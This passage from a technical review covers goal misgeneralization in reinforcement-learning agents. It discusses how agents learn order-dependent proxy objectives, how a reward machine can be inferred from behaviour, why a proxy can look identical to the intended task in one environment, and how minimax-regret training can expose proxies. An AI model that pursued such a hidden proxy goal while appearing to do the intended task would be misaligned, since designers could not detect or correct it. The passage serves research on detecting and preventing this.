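The agent clearly kept its ability to cross difficult terrain, but its ability to find the correct order is less certain. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it couldn't solve the task when no bot was present. An agent from a simpler version of their training did learn to find the order by experimenting, but they designed the later training to prevent this so that the agent would keep learning from the expert. It is unknown whether quick tuning would restore this skill. This uncertainty weakens the case for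 goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, although the agent could have avoided most of its losses by staying away from the spheres.

While the partner is present, the agent can follow it without remembering the order. Another test by Bhoopchand and colleagues is better evidence for an order-dependent proxy. A bot demonstrated an incorrect route for half an episode and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating the route alone. The objective "visit the spheres in the demonstrated order" would explain this behavior, and the agent would need memory to pursue it.

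The evidence is a plot of a single episode, and it has two other plausible explanations. The agent may have memorized a path through the landscape instead of an order of spheres, as the researchers acknowledge. Or it may have the intended objective but mistakenly believe that demonstrations are always correct, since it had met only nearly perfect experts in training. The researchers found a unit in the network whose activity rose whenever the agent entered a sphere, and they suggest that it signals an expected reward. Penalties reduced this activity when the agent was alone but not when the bot was present. This fits a mistaken belief, as in the Frozen T-Maze, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a few activity plots.

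### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that changes only the order of events and tests whether an agent competently pursues a different order-dependent goal. Brown and Young's 2026 experiments test preferences between objects, and none of the three experiments described here changes only the order of events.

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a change that would come much closer to distinguishing a wrong objective from a failed ability. The spheres would move when the bot disappears, but the correct order would stay the same. After a wrong demonstration, an agent that had memorized a path would head for the old positions, while one that had learned the order would find efficient routes to the spheres in their new positions and visit them in the same wrong order. The second agent might still mistakenly believe that this order earns a reward.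 That explanation would be less likely if the agent had first trained with both reliable and unreliable bots and still followed the wrong order despite the penalties.

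## Finding and removing a proxy objective

The moving-spheres experiment that Bhoopchand and colleagues propose would compare a few possible objectives chosen beforehand. A more ambitious approach is to infer the agent's reward machine from its behaviour without listing candidates first. If that worked in general, a designer could identify a proxy objective before deployment. In practice, behaviour in one environment can't distinguish between some objectives, and an order-dependent proxy can be among them.

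### Inferring a reward machine from behaviour

Shehab and colleagues consider an observer who knows the environment and its labels and can see how the agent acts, but can't see the rewards or the memory state. They assume that the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \lambda H_t\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities at that step, and $\lambda > 0$ sets the weight of the entropy. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. An agent of this kind favours actions that lead to more reward but takes every action some of the time, so its behaviour eventually covers every attainable history.

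The agent chooses its actions by the environment state $s$ and the memory state $u$. The observer can't see $u$ and has to describe the behaviour in terms of the labels so far. The prefix tree policy does this by giving the action probabilities for each environment state and each label sequence $\sigma$ that can lead there:

$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s, \delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)\big).$$

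Here $\delta_u^*(u_0, \sigma)$ is the memory state that the machine reaches from $u_0$ after processing all of $\sigma$. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent with respect to an environment if their optimal agents have the same prefix tree policy there. No further observation in that environment can distinguish policy-equivalent machines.

The inference relies only on the rule that two histories lead to different memory states if the agent acts differently after them in the same environment state. Otherwise the right-hand side of the equation would be the same for both. For example, an agent that pursues the intended task and starts in cell 4 of the original corridor steps left at first, then steps right from the same cell once it has the key. The empty history and "key" therefore lead to different memory states. The converse doesn't hold, because an agent may act identically in two different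 memory states.

The algorithm collects every pair of histories, up to a chosen length, that the rule separates. It then searches for a machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different memory states. It tries one memory state first and adds another whenever the search fails. A standard Boolean satisfiability solver runs the search, with a true-or-false variable for each possible transition. Finally, the algorithm finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

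### How long the histories have to be

Histories can be arbitrarily long, and a machine that fits all the short ones might fail on a longer one. Shehab and colleagues prove that this can't happen beyond a depth of

$$|S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

where depth is the length of the longest label sequence the observer considers, $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of memory states.

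The proof uses the same product of an environment and two machines that was used to compare rewards. Suppose the inferred machine sends two long histories to the same memory state even though the agent acts differently after them. If the true and inferred machines run side by side in the environment, each step gives a triple of the environment state and the two memory states. At most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ such triples exist, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same triple. After enough cuts, both histories fit within the bound. The agent still acts differently after them, since the true memory states haven't changed, but the inferred machine still sends both to one memory state, so the algorithm would already have ruled it out.

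The bound allows for the worst case, and the examples needed far less:

| Task | Environment states | Memory states allowed | Depth bound | Depth used | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | the true one |
| Stack blocks in arrangements a, b, c | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | the true one |
| Stack a, then b, avoiding d | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 solutions |
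| Stack a, then b, avoiding d | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | one smaller than the true one |

Where the last column gives a single machine, the only other machines that fit are copies with the memory states renamed. In the patrol task, the solver found six solutions, one for each way to name the three memory states other than the initial one. The figure of more than 1,000 counts solutions, so it can include the same machine under several names. The hallway grid has fewer cells than the original grid but needed longer histories, because the agent has to pass through the hallway between any two rooms.

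Prior knowledge about the task can reduce the computation the search needs. In the patrol task, seeing the same label several times in a row has the same effect as seeing it once. When Shehab and colleagues built this into the search, the number of separated pairs fell from 168,341 to 7,264, and the solver's time fell from about 7 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

### Success and failure that look the same

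The last two rows of the table concern a robot that moves three coloured blocks between three piles. It must build arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. If it succeeds, it gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards.

Once the robot has succeeded or failed, nothing it does affects its reward, so it moves blocks at random. Its behaviour therefore looks the same after "a, b", which is a success, as after "a, d, b", which is a failure, and the rule for separating histories does not separate the two. With four memory states allowed, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions. With three, only one machine structure fits, apart from renaming. It has only one memory state in which the robot acts at random, so success and failure share that state.

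The smaller machine can still account for the robot avoiding d. Shehab and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. A machine that gives 10 for completing b, 0.2 for reaching d and nothing afterwards would produce the same behaviour as the true one. This machine distinguishes success from failure through its rewards instead of its memory states, so a designer who looked only at the inferred memory states would miss the distinction.

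### Equivalence in one environment

Policy equivalence depends on the environment. In the original corridor, the four objectives give the same rewards on every attainable history, so they are policy-equivalent and their optimal agents behave identically. Before reaching the door, the agent has the same preference for moving right whether or not it has collected the key. The algorithm would therefore not separate those histories and would return the two-state door-alone machine, even for an agent that had learned the intended task perfectly.

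Shehab and colleagues' guarantee holds here, because the door-alone machine reproduces the agent's behaviour in the original corridor. The guarantee doesn't extend to the swapped corridor, where the four objectives lead to different behaviour. To tell the objectives apart, an observer would need to watch the agent in an environment where the order of events can vary.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, ran into the same limit with a method that needs much less data. Their agent moves in an 8 × 8 grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles, and wind sometimes pushes it downwards. The task is to reach a recharging tile while avoiding lava, and if the agent gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. In one of the two demonstrations, the agent slips into the water and detours to a drying tile.

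If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, that detour would be surprising. The method measures surprise as the negative logarithm of a demonstration's probability under a proposed task. It looks for a path that the agent could have taken instead, such as going straight from the water to the recharging tile, and tries labelling that path as a failure. It then searches for a small automaton that fits the new label. Repeating these steps favours automata with a low total of

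$$\text{size of the automaton} + \theta \times \text{surprise of the demonstrations},$$

where $\theta$ weighs one against the other. When the researchers told the method in advance about the lava and the need to recharge, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton, and it discovered the rule about drying off from a single unfinished demonstration.

The best automata still differed from the true one on some sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this to the layout and the 15-step planning horizon, which together made one of the tiles a dead end, so the demonstrations couldn't show what the task required after it. They conclude that if two tasks lead to strongly correlated behaviour in an environment, demonstrations there can't distinguish them without strong prior assumptions or other information. Their method assumes in advance that smaller automata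 are more likely, which would favour the door-alone proxy in the original corridor.

### Choosing which trajectories to examine

Collecting every history up to a given depth soon becomes impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially. Shehab and colleagues also drop the assumption that the observer knows the labels in their 2026 extension, so the algorithm has to infer which cells count as the same event. The depth bound stays the same, but many more machines fit the early data.

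Their solution is to examine only the trajectories that are likely to eliminate candidates. The algorithm starts with all trajectories up to a modest depth and samples some of the machines that fit them. It then generates pairs of longer trajectories that end in the same cell, and scores each pair by

$$\min(\text{machines that merge the pair},\ \text{machines that separate it}).$$

A pair of trajectories scores highest if half of the sampled machines send both to the same memory state and the other half don't. The algorithm checks how the agent acts after each trajectory in the highest-scoring pairs. If the agent acts differently after the two, every machine that sends them to the same state is wrong. If it acts the same, the pair rules out no machines, because the agent could act the same way in two different memory states.

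In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions remained at depth 6. When the algorithm sampled 200 candidates at a time, examining selected trajectories up to depth 13 reduced these to 36 in 96.6% of 30 trials. All 36 are the true machine with its memory states and labels renamed. Choosing trajectories at random left an average of 378 solutions at the same depth.

| | All trajectories to depth 9 | Selected trajectories to depth 13 |
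|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Separated pairs | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The running time fell by only about half because the selective method spent 2,350 seconds on the initial problem at depth 6. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, more than 150,000 solutions fitted the data at depth 3, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them. With 100 sampled candidates, the algorithm converged on the true machine by depth 12 in all 15 trials, while random selection had made almost no progress by depth 20.

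### What a trained agent doesn't provide

A trained network is ideal for this method in one respect, because an analyst can give it any trajectory and read its action probabilities directly, without waiting for it to produce that trajectory. However, the theorems require an optimal agent, a known environment model and a known limit on memory, and usually none of these conditions holds for a trained agent.

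**Optimal behaviour.** The rule for separating histories treats any difference in action probabilities as evidence of a different memory state. This is right for an exactly optimal agent, but a neural network's probabilities would probably differ slightly after almost every history, so the rule, applied literally, would give almost every history its own memory state. Ignoring small differences would help, but someone has to choose the threshold. Larger differences can also be accidental. The PPO agents in the Frozen T-Maze had settled into a routine, and their actions outside it may reflect a poor estimate of the reward. The algorithm would treat the effects of such errors as part of the agents' objective.

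There has been some progress on the statistical part of this problem. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), a journal version of the original work, adds a continuous robotic arm and real data from experiments with mice to the grid and block examples. The 2026 extension refers readers to that version for ways to handle errors in estimating a policy from a finite sample. A larger sample reduces these errors, but it doesn't reduce a network's departures from optimal behaviour.

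The observer has to know the environment's transition probabilities to work out which rewards would make the behaviour optimal. A designer with a simulator can often get these probabilities, at least if the environment has few enough states to list. The 2026 method still assumes discrete states and actions.

**A known limit on memory.** The depth bound is too large to be useful if the only known limit on memory is what the network could store. A recurrent network with 20 on-off units could have $2^{20}$ memory states. On the 16 cells of the patrol grid, the bound would be $16 \times 2^{40}$, or about 17.6 trillion labels. A designer can assume a smaller machine, but the guarantee then holds only if that assumption is correct.

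### Tests for suspected proxies

Checking a short list of suspected proxies is much easier than inferring a machine from scratch. The bounds on distinguishing histories guarantee that any two different machines give different outputs on some fairly short history. A behavioural test also requires the two objectives to lead to different actions. For example, the objective with separate rewards for the key and the door leads to the same walk in the original corridor as the intended task.

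Splitting the candidates evenly also helps here. With the key in cell 2 and the door in cell 5, a start in cell 3 usually eliminates only one of the four corridor objectives, because only the door-alone agent steps right. From cell 4, the first step eliminates two, whichever way the agent goes. If it steps right, the rest of the episode separates the door-alone and any-order objectives. If it steps left, the intended task and the key-first objective remain, and separating them requires another layout, such as the ring.

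A proxy that nobody thought of can pass all of these tests, because the designer chose them to tell apart the objectives they had listed. Changing the training, by contrast, can work against proxies that nobody has thought of.

### Randomising the order of events

The simplest change is to vary the order of events in training. If a designer places the start, the key and the door at random in three different cells of the corridor, $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ layouts are possible. The table counts the layouts in which the best behaviour for a proxy can fail to be the best for the intended task. Each row includes the mirror-image order.

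| Order along the corridor | Layouts | Conflict with door alone | Conflict with any order | Conflict with key first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, key, door | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, start, door | 40 | 40 | 26 | 0 |
| Start, door, key | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 66 | 40 |

The second row covers the 26 layouts where the door is at least as close to the start as the key is. In 12 of them the distances are equal, so an any-order agent might happen to fetch the key first.

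Every proxy conflicts with the intended task in at least a third of the layouts, so an agent that pursued one would lose a large share of the available reward. Randomising only the starting cell would penalise proxies much less. With the key still in cell 2 and the door in cell 5, the agent always starts either to the left of the key or between the key and the door, so it can always reach the key first and loses no reward by pursuing the key-first objective.

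Randomisation works less well when the revealing order is rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained networks on randomly generated maze levels and varied the share of levels in which a proxy conflicted with the true goal. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. Ordinary training on random levels produced the proxy until about 10% of levels were conflicting ones. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is to go to the dish that usually holds the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this.

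A temporal task with many events can easily fall below such thresholds. Eight events can occur in $8! = 40{,}320$ orders. If a proxy differs from the intended task on just one of them, the difference would show up in about 0.0025% of episodes with uniformly random orders. Most proxies would differ on more orders, and one that confused the order of a single pair of events would usually differ on about half. But a designer who doesn't know the proxy can't tell in advance which case applies.

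### Training against the worst case

Instead of sampling levels from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm can look for the levels where the agent does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected return on the true goal. Minimax-regret training seeks the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels to make it as large as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting those levels, however rare they were originally.

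Using regret instead of low reward matters because an adversary that minimized the agent's reward could choose corridors in which no agent can reach the key in time. Every policy would earn 0 there, and the agent would learn nothing. Regret is also 0 in such a level, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

#### The theorem

If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, the theorem guarantees that its expected return on the true goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of levels it meets after training, drawn from the set available to the adversary.

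The proof relies on the agent being able to observe which level it is in. One policy can therefore act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0 and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Its average regret over any mixture of levels can't exceed its worst-case regret, so its return after deployment is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible.

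Training on a fixed distribution gives no such guarantee, because a policy that follows the proxy loses little reward on average if the layouts that expose it are rare. An adversary could present those layouts every time, and the same policy would then lose nearly all the reward.

#### Does it cover objectives with memory?

As stated, the theorem covers Markov rewards $R(s, a, s')$ and policies that depend only on the level and the current state. The key-and-door task on the corridor's cells satisfies neither condition. Adding the intended machine's memory state to the state fixes this. Each corridor then has 6 × 3 = 18 states, the intended reward is Markov, and the theorem applies without change.

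The same addition wasn't enough for listing the possible objectives, because the any-order proxy needs memory that the intended machine lacks. That missing memory doesn't matter here, because the theorem bounds the agent's loss on the intended task and its proof never uses the proxy. The proof also doesn't assume a memoryless policy, so the theorem holds for an agent with any memory of the past. To apply it, the designer has to know the intended task's memory states but doesn't have to guess the proxy.

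The agent needs memory to benefit from the guarantee. A network that observes only the layout and its current cell can't reliably fetch the key and come back past its starting point, so its smallest achievable worst-case regret is well above 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for partially observable environments, in which this unavoidable regret weakens the bound. The networks in their experiments had no recurrent memory, but their tasks didn't require it.

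#### What the corridor would require

With memory and the full set of 120 layouts, an agent whose worst-case regret is at most 0.05 can fail to complete the task at most about 5.4% of the time in any layout. No layout takes more than nine steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the best return is at least $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. An agent that fails with probability $p$ in some layout therefore has a regret of at least $0.92p$ there. An agent that pursues the door-alone or any-order objective and then stops would fail every time in many of the layouts.

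The adversary can only use layouts that exist in training. If it could move the starting cell but not the key or the door, it could not penalize the key-first proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state their assumption that some available level distinguishes the proxy from the true goal, and suggest that other approaches may be necessary if none does. They mention, for example, an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert for help, with a penalty for asking.

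The reward also has to be correct in the unusual layouts. A designer who has only seen the key come first may not have decided whether an agent that touches the door too early should still be able to earn the reward. In the corridor, the intended machine allows this but the key-first machine doesn't. If the designer implemented the key-first machine by mistake, training against the worst case would thoroughly teach the agent the wrong objective.

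Some proxy objectives go undetected even when the agent performs perfectly in all 120 layouts. For example, a proxy might give its one reward when the agent reaches the door, provided that the last event before it was collecting a key. With only two kinds of event, nothing but further keys can come between the first key and the next door, so this proxy agrees with the intended task on every history. The two differ only if a new kind of event is possible. If the agent has to pull a lever after collecting the key, the history "key, lever, door" completes the intended task but earns no reward under the proxy. The designer would need to include levers in the training levels to expose the difference.

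#### Results in gridworlds

Practical methods only approximate the ideal adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust prioritized level replay, which samples random levels, stores those where it estimates the agent's regret to be highest, and trains the agent on them. They also tested ACCEL, which does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both were generally better than ordinary training at preventing the proxy when conflicting levels were rare. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the underlying levels conflicted with the proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

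The most powerful combination was ACCEL with the exact maximum return for each level. It remained robust in all three environments at every non-zero share of conflicting levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000. The methods in the main experiments failed when the original levels contained no conflicts, because the edits couldn't create any. Even then, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization if the researchers allowed edits that introduced conflicts, such as moving the cheese out of the corner.

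Calculating the best possible return is often difficult, so the researchers also tried estimating how much better the agent could do in a level by subtracting its current average return from the highest it had ever achieved there. In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training on random levels. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the conflicting levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate was too low.

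The same error could be severe with order-dependent proxies. In the swapped corridor, an agent that seeks only the door stops after two steps. If it never fetches the key and returns to the door, its highest return and estimated regret there are both 0. The adversary would then skip the layout that exposes the proxy. Accidental success is even less likely when the task requires a long sequence of events.

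A designer who has written the intended task as a reward machine can avoid this problem when the environment is small. Ordinary planning on the product of the environment and the machine gives the exact best return, and in the corridor it involves only 18 states per layout. Nobody appears to have combined the two methods to test an order-dependent proxy. In the maze experiments, the proxies were to go to a corner, go to a dish or collect too many keys, each of which an agent can pursue from what it currently sees.
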